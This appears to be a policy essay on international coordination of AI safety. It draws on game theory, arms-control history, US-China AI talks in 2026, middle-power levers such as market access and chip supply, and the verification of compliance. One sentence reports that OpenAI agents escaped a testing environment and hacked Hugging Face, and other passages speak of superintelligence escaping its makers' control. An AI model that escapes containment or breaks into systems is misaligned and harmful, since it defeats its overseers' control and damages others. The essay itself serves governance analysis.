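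Agreement becomes easier in one respect, because the tenth state has no reason to free-ride. When the other nine restrain themselves, it gains 7 by joining and nothing by staying out. This is a stag hunt with ten players. But a state that cares less about the danger can prevent agreement. If the tenth state's rulers think the risk is exaggerated and value safety at only 2, restraint would leave them 1 worse off, so they refuse and the other nine lose 63 between them.

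The nine can persuade the holdout that the danger is real, pay it slightly more than 1, or threaten it with a penalty of more than 1. If they offer payment, the holdout can ask for far more than it needs, because it knows that its consent is worth up to 63 to the others. Other states may also start to express doubts about the danger in the hope of being paid.

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since any country where the virus survived could reinfect the rest. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States provided money and staff, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The two superpowers cooperated on this during the Cold War, although neither dominated the other. But a state that refuses to restrain its AI may expect to get ahead of its rivals, whereas the countries where smallpox persisted mostly needed help, and none of them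 expected to get ahead of its neighbours by keeping the virus.

AI probably lies somewhere between the two examples. Suppose, as in the unilateralist's curse, that each careless state has an independent chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is 10%, ten careless states produce a 65% chance of at least one disaster. The risk falls to 47% if four of them become careful and to 10% if nine do, so a partial coalition is well worth having. If each careless state's chance is 90%, the risk is still 90% after nine of the ten become careful. Careless release of hacking tools seems closer to the 10% case. A superintelligence that escapes its makers' control would be closer to the 90% case, where the states outside an agreement matter more than the number inside it. For now, though, only the United States and China can build the most capable models, so an agreement between those two could be complete.

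### Five naval powers

Arms control is the closest thing to a historical test of these ideas, because it also required rivals to give up strength. No state dominated the rest after the First World War, yet five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, they also stopped building capital ships for ten years.

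This counts against the strong form of hegemonic stability theory, but the evidence is mixed. The United States had the money to outbuild everyone, and Britain and Japan knew it. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so the American delegation knew that Japan would accept 60% of the American tonnage while Japanese diplomats were still holding out for 70%. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

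The ten percentage points mattered because Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the Americans would have had an advantage of 1.43 to 1, which was too small. At 60%, they had 1.67 to 1. Many Japanese officers resented the deal from the start. Competition also shifted to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number until another treaty restricted them in 1930. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

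Three powers have a harder time agreeing on ratios of strength than two do. Two rivals can agree to be equal, but three cannot each be as strong as the other two combined, so each has to worry about the other two forming an alliance.

### Two superpowers, and now a third

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to rough equality only after the Soviets had caught up. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, turned down an American proposal to limit missile defences. By late 1969 the Soviet Union had nearly matched the United States in long-range land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began, leading to two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, later cut to one. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but didn't limit the warheads each missile could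 carry, so both sides added warheads. A second treaty, SALT II, stalled in the US Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and was never approved, but both governments roughly kept to its limits for some years.

China is now in a position like the Soviet Union's in 1967. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, notes that no successor includes China. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin admitted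 that the declaration was not binding. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same pledge about nuclear war 41 years earlier.

Japan in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in 1967 objected to limits that would have fixed them in second place, as China does today. This suggests that Beijing would resist a cap on AI compute set in proportion to what each side has now, since the United States has about 16 times as much available. Washington would resist an equal cap because it would wipe out most of the American advantage. The two sides might more easily agree on rules that don't depend on who is ahead, such as a shared list of tests to run before release.

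The superpowers also needed other countries to cooperate. In 1967 they put forward identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. American allies also had the protection of American weapons. When South Korea and Taiwan explored building a bomb in the 1970s, the United States pressured them until they stopped.

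In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. This is a fair success, because a world with four nuclear states outside the treaty is safer than one with twenty, but it would be a failure if a single outsider could doom everyone.

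### Treaties under American primacy

The theory should fit the years after 1991 best. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons completely, opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, and nearly every state has joined. The United States did much to bring it about, but an agreement made under the earlier order also helped. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The convention's negotiators also gave states a reason to join by barring members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies feared losing exports, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention.

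The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did much worse under the same hegemon. It could take effect only when 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors, had ratified it, so any one of them could block it. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would is only about 10%. President Clinton was the first leader to sign, but in 1999 the treaty won only 48 of the 67 Senate votes it needed. By 2025 it lacked nine of the 44 ratifications, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some effect, because only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device between 2000 and 2025.

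In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which it no longer thought it needed. A hegemon can do much to advance a treaty, but it can also leave one with little fear of the consequences. When the hegemon is the United States, 34 senators can block ratification of a treaty that the rest of the world wants.

These cases are too few to show which order produces more agreements. Each change of order also coincided with other changes, such as nuclear weapons, spy satellites and the end of communism in Europe, whose effects cannot be separated. The fate of the test-ban treaty arguably had more to do with the Senate than with unipolarity. Looking only at famous treaties also leaves out most of the failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Governments may also agree most readily to give up what they do not much want. George Downs,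 David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Chemical weapons were of modest use to armies with good alternatives, but frontier AI is widely considered much more useful.

A few cases can still disprove an absolute claim. The naval and missile treaties show that rivals can limit important weapons without a hegemon, and the test-ban treaty shows that the presence of a hegemon does not guarantee success.

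### Why the United States rejects global rules

In AI, the United States resembles the 1930s America that Kindleberger described, able to lead but unwilling. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the United Nations that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. Kratsios (2026) justified this in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, arguing that governance must be local to fit the needs of particular people and that bureaucracy would slow the adoption of AI.

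Trump repeated the refusal at the UN on 22 September 2026. He called international supervision a "globalist scheme" and compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had just called for binding safety measures. On 19 November, Trump told a Shenzhen summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that he would not allow global regulation to stifle it, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

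American officials have given both of the reasons against restraint that we would expect from the ten-state example. One is that the leader gives up too much by holding back. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The other is that restraint brings little benefit. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kratsios describing existential risk as an "ideological fixation". It matters which reason weighs more, because a bad enough accident could change the mind of a government that doubts the danger, while a government that mainly fears losing its lead would also need to see China hold back.

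Washington does cooperate where it can choose its partners. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to closer work with other countries on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Secure chip supplies are the kind of benefit that Snidal said a hegemon can reserve for members. Safety from a runaway AI cannot be restricted in this way, but the United States could still promote it by offering chips to countries that accept safety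 rules.

China publicly takes the opposite position. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, where China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). CSIS sees Beijing's support for governance through the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. That suspicion is reasonable, because a government risks little by calling for strict global rules when it expects its rival to block them. China's speeches are therefore weak evidence of which agreements it would sign.

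### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has at the UN. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both official texts, which are nearly the same except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence.

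Neither government has said which incidents would call for an alert or how much it would have to reveal, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is also not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental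 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

In a Cold War precedent from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. That threshold was fairly easy to define. AI incidents are more varied, and a warning about one could reveal what a secret model can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

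On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. The ministry's account included Trump's support for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

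The most striking result of the meeting rests on the word of Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It adds that nobody has said whether one person could approve a whole operation or would have to approve every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

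If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are easy to make, since few leaders want a machine to start a war. They could become harder to keep in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Such reliance would not break the promise as Bessent described it, because an officer with only ten seconds to approve a strike would still satisfy it.

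None of this restrains the race. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and three days before the summit the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim for now was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

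That is well short of SALT, but the superpowers also started small, setting up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles. The United States and China may not have nine years to act on AI. The next chance is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year.

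## What states behind the leading two can do

The talks between Washington and Beijing exclude nearly everyone an AI disaster could hurt. Middle powers such as Germany, Japan and Canada cannot command either government, but they have things that the two leading countries and their companies want, including customers, parts for making chips, respected testers and neutral places to negotiate.

### Conditions on market access

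A government can forbid a developer to sell an AI model on its territory until the model has passed safety tests. It needs a law, people able to judge the results and a market that the developer doesn't want to lose. Countries with small markets can gain influence by acting together, but only if they agree on what to test. Suppose a developer makes 2 units of profit a year in each of ten countries, and a set of tests costs it 5. If only one country insists on the tests, the developer leaves that country. If all ten accept the same tests, the developer pays 5 to keep a profit of 20. But if each insists on its own tests, the developer leaves all ten, because each set of tests costs more than the country is worth to it.

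The developer must also believe the threat. A country that bans the best model leaves its own firms with a worse one, and the developer may wait for those firms to complain. The United States can also retaliate against a ban. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American technology companies.

Restricting market access would mainly influence American companies, which have many paying customers abroad. It would have less effect on the Chinese developers that let anyone download their models for free, since they lose little when a market closes. Testing before sale can also come too late. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a testing environment. A rule about which models a company may sell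 in Berlin does not cover what it runs in its own data centres in Texas. Governments could address this by also setting conditions for the company, for example by refusing to license any model from a developer that won't show how it contains its systems during training.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on as before, and thought that the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour. Enforcement would probably be faster than a treaty, but it could only work on companies with staff, property or sales within a court's reach.

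### Withholding parts of the chip supply

The American lead in chips depends on the Dutch machine-maker ASML, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and several less famous suppliers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in AI chips, Japanese firms supply a large share of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking, and Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors inside ASML's most advanced machines. Any of these countries could disrupt the production of new AI chips. To do so for safety, a government would need the legal power to refuse exports, a clear demand that the buyer could meet, and a willingness to accept lost income and retaliation.

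So far, suppliers have mostly used this power against China and at Washington's request. Using it against the United States would be much harder, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection and the Dutch machines contain vital American parts, including a light source developed in San Diego.

An embargo also works slowly, because the target country keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and is adding 100 a year. After a complete six-month cut-off, it would have 100 units instead of 150. That would slow a race somewhat, but it could not stop a training run that had already begun. The country would also start building its own replacements, as China has done, so a later embargo would be less of a threat.

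Winter-Levy and his co-authors, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, nevertheless recommend that middle powers look for leverage of this kind. They argue that it is useful in almost any future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. But they want it used to stop the United States from cutting these countries off from the best models, which can conflict with using it to seek American restraint. If the Netherlands promised to keep supplying machines in exchange for guaranteed access to American AI, it would have little left to offer in exchange for restraint.

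### Testing together

A testing institute needs specialists, computing power and access to models before their release. Few countries can provide all three, so sharing the work makes sense. Britain and Norway announced on 12 November 2026 that their AI institutes would exchange good practice on security and testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. A shared institute could serve governments that have no specialists of their own. It could also appeal to developers, who would rather satisfy one respected tester than ten. It would make the market conditions described above much easier to impose, because every member could demand the same tests.

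The institute's weakness is that it depends on others to act. Unless a law compels them, developers decide which models to hand over and how closely anyone may examine them. The institute can publish a worrying result but can't block a release.

Pooling can also lead institutes to use the same tests and so miss the same flaws. Suppose each test misses a certain dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If three institutes use tests that fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three run the same test, the chance is still 20%. Institutes therefore do best to share access and findings while keeping some of their methods different, even though developers would prefer a single standard procedure.

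### Convening and mediation

A state does not need a large market or a chip industry to bring other states together to negotiate. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, campaigned at the UN for an agreement to stop their spread, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961. Six years later, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finland and Austria played a smaller part by hosting the SALT talks in Helsinki and Vienna.

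A mediator needs the trust of both sides. It is most useful in a stag hunt, where each rival would hold back if it were sure the other would too. The mediator can ask each side in private what it would accept and propose terms that neither wants to offer first. It can do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rivals already understand each other and still want to race.

Other states have limited influence when one of the leading two does not want an agreement. In the 1980s, Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, all respected go-betweens, offered a practical plan to help monitor a halt to nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had paused its own tests and was receptive, but the Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and declined.

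### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN in New York. It was the most prominent attempt so far by middle powers to convene states on AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first signatories. One is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the other 21 come from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

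A day later the list had grown to 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting on 28 October, though they may not all have signed. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

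The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

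Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has inspectors and agreements that let them into nuclear sites. Stubb and Støre have so far asked states only to explore the idea, and their appeal is not binding and contains no thresholds or request for a slowdown. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal. After the October meeting, experts from interested countries were due to study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, was pleased with the appeal, but Aguirre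 (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

France launched its own initiative on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

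Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The hosts therefore obtained promises from two leading American developers without the American government's agreement. That is an advantage of working with companies directly, but such promises are easy to drop. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The companies did agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise,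 and that promise would mean much more if the six governments wrote strict standards into law.

### Four futures for middle powers

How useful each of these levers is depends on how AI develops. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", their term for how far the leading systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

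In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the leaders and everyone else is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, because the leaders have far more compute and have learned to prevent distillation and protect their secrets. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration access, and the three authors see the restrictions of June 2026 as an early example. Having few developers makes a safety agreement easier, since few parties need to sign it. But middle powers would have little say in it. They would be too desperate for access to threaten a boycott, and only those with a place in the chip supply chain could bargain.

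If the gap is large but progress is slow, governments have time to build testing institutes and negotiate. The leader could also offer countries that adopt safety rules better access to its AI, as the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

Fast progress with a small gap between the leading systems and the rest looks worst for coordination. Many countries and companies could soon run systems nearly as powerful as the best, so a weakest-link problem would spread beyond the United States and China before diplomats could respond. Countries could more easily threaten to set conditions on access to their markets, because if they banned one model they could use another. But those conditions would achieve less, because the dangerous capabilities would be available from so many other places.

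If progress were slow and the gap small, AI would be more like an ordinary industry. Buyers could choose between suppliers, and regulators would have time to learn from accidents. Middle powers would have the most influence over safety in this scenario, although it is probably also the one in which that influence is least needed.

The present does not fit neatly into any of the four scenarios. AI progress is fast, and the US government has shown that it can cut off foreign users. But Chinese developers trail American ones by only about seven months, partly because of distillation, and Chokepoint World requires a larger gap.

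### A treaty without the superpowers

Some campaigners want middle powers to go much further than Stubb and Støre. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that states prohibit its development for 20 years and use the time to build international oversight. This would be difficult because Washington and Beijing would have to agree.

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues from ControlAI and the London AI company Conjecture argue that a middle power has little hope of winning the race, so it is tempted to ally with one superpower and trust it to control its AI and respect its ally's independence afterwards. They call this the "Vassal's Wager" and advise against it, because the ally has almost no influence over either outcome. They propose instead that middle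 powers sign a binding treaty among themselves without waiting for the superpowers. Members would ban superintelligence at home, restrict exports of what others need to build it and limit imports of AI services from outside the group. If an outsider kept trying to build it, members would impose heavier sanctions. In the last resort, they would treat the attempt as a threat to their survival and claim a right to defend themselves.

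Middle powers have led treaties without the great powers. Canada led the push for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. The ban still did a great deal of good, because every minefield a member clears saves lives whatever other countries do. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A ban on superintelligence would be more like the nuclear treaty, since its members would be giving up something they were not about to build.

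Amadori and colleagues know this, so their treaty relies on pressure, which would have to be severe. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage would put up with years of sanctions, but few of its trading partners would. A threat of force against a nuclear power would be even less credible. The plan looks more promising if the superpowers already have doubts. A ready-made treaty with many members would then make it easier for them to stop together, and the cost of sanctions might tip a close decision.

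### Can middle powers act together?

The *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman has pointed out how dependent these countries are on the United States. Many buy their weapons, cloud computing and best AI models there, and in June the US government took less than two weeks to reverse an expansion of foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced model. A government that fears losing all three will hesitate to threaten an American company.

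It is unclear which countries belong in the group. The first signatories of the September appeal range from Germany, one of the world's largest economies, to Iceland, with about 400,000 people. India and Brazil did not sign at the start. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not either, so most of the governments that could interrupt the chip supply were missing, with the Netherlands the main exception.

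Their interests also differ. The United Arab Emirates wants American chips for its huge data centres, while Kenya needs expertise and affordable access. Canada signed both appeals, and shortly before the second, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The two policies are compatible, but a government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to be lenient with it.

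Defenders of cooperation accept much of this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but maintains that together they can keep a real choice over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help. Dependence is a good reason for weak states to combine, and the example with ten markets shows how much they could gain. But a coalition could secure its members' choice of suppliers while doing nothing for safety, and it might even build a third set of frontier models.

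### More mediators or more vetoes

Whether extra powers help depends largely on what they do. As customers, suppliers, testers and hosts, they add pressure and ideas without adding a competitor. If they become frontier developers, they join the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team of equal standing lowers average safety. The new power could then also veto an agreement on restraint. The European Union would do more for AI safety as a very large customer than as a third pole in AI, although many Europeans have good reasons to want their own models.

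The design of an agreement also affects whether other states can block it. The test-ban treaty gave 44 states a veto over its entry into force. An AI agreement could start as soon as the United States and China had ratified it, and let others join later. Middle powers could not then delay its start, but they could still help to draft it, test models under it and close their markets to those who broke it.

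Rivalry between the leaders also gives middle powers room to bargain that they would lack under a single hegemon, since a country that one leader refuses can turn to the other. But this can also harm safety. If the United States made access to chips conditional on strict rules, a government that disliked the rules could turn to China, which might be happy to supply it. Middle powers can therefore help most when the two leaders already want similar safeguards but need help to trust each other. When the leaders disagree about safety itself, some middle powers will probably side with whichever demands less of them.

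## How compliance is monitored

States that agree to limit AI need evidence that the others are complying. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that would suffer badly by restraining itself alone had to be more than 90% sure that its rival would do the same. Suppose it starts out 70% sure, and then inspectors who would catch a violation 80% of the time find nothing. An honest rival always passes this inspection and a cheating one passes 20% of the time, so the state can now be 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92%, sure, which is enough to make restraint the better choice. But inspectors who can catch violations also see things that their hosts want to hide.

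### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could often preserve the same balance of power for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors would also learn where their forces are and how to defeat them. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain the lack of agreements, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

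Their model gives the first requirement a fairly simple form. Let λ be the chance that a cheating state gets its new weapon in a given month, and τ the chance that monitors catch it if it doesn't. *S* is what the state gains from the agreement and *P* is what it would gain from the weapon, both compared with having no agreement. Leaving aside the cost of the weapons programme and the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if

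[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *P*.

The part in square brackets is the chance that the agreement ends that month, either because the weapon works and everyone finds out or because monitors catch the attempt. Suppose *S* is 10 and *P* is 50. Monitors must then catch at least 21% of attempts if the chance of success is 5% a month, 44% if it is 10%, and 71% if it is 15%. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than half of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack on the inspected state worthwhile. An agreement is then possible in the first two cases but not in the third, even though both sides would prefer one. Technologies that develop quickly and offer a large prize need the most intrusive inspections, and many people expect AI to be one of them.

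Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different periods. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

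In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to visit his palaces and the security service that guarded him, while the United States was helping Iraqis trying to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

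The United States and the Soviet Union eased the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two countries settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

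Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and other things were changing at the same time. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was keener on arms control than his predecessors. But the records show that officials in several countries worried about the inspections themselves, so the trade-off was real, even if it was not always decisive.

### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. It sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors checking a widely used technology will also see much else in the country. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few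 uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would expose their nuclear industry to industrial espionage, but they mentioned no wider military danger.

Between 1978 and 1989, the superpowers tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose sensitive military and commercial work. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of dual use and risky inspection a "dead zone" for arms control and predict that AI will fall into it. They suggest that limiting how states use AI might work better than limiting what AI they possess, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

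Their prediction seems more convincing for AI in weapons than for the training of frontier models. A safety agreement could cover both civilian and military models, and then inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would need to know how large a training run was and whether the developer followed the rules, and the largest runs take buildings full of chips. Inspections could still expose unrelated sensitive information, because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

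Inspecting AI also carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's files takes away the model itself, not just notes about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore consider only methods that could keep models, data and code safe from theft. Copying also makes disarmament harder to prove. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, but watching someone delete a model does not show that no copies remain.

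There is also no instrument that can measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that INF inspectors could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, and experts on both sides could check the reading. Methods for working out what goes on inside AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

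### Monitoring through chips

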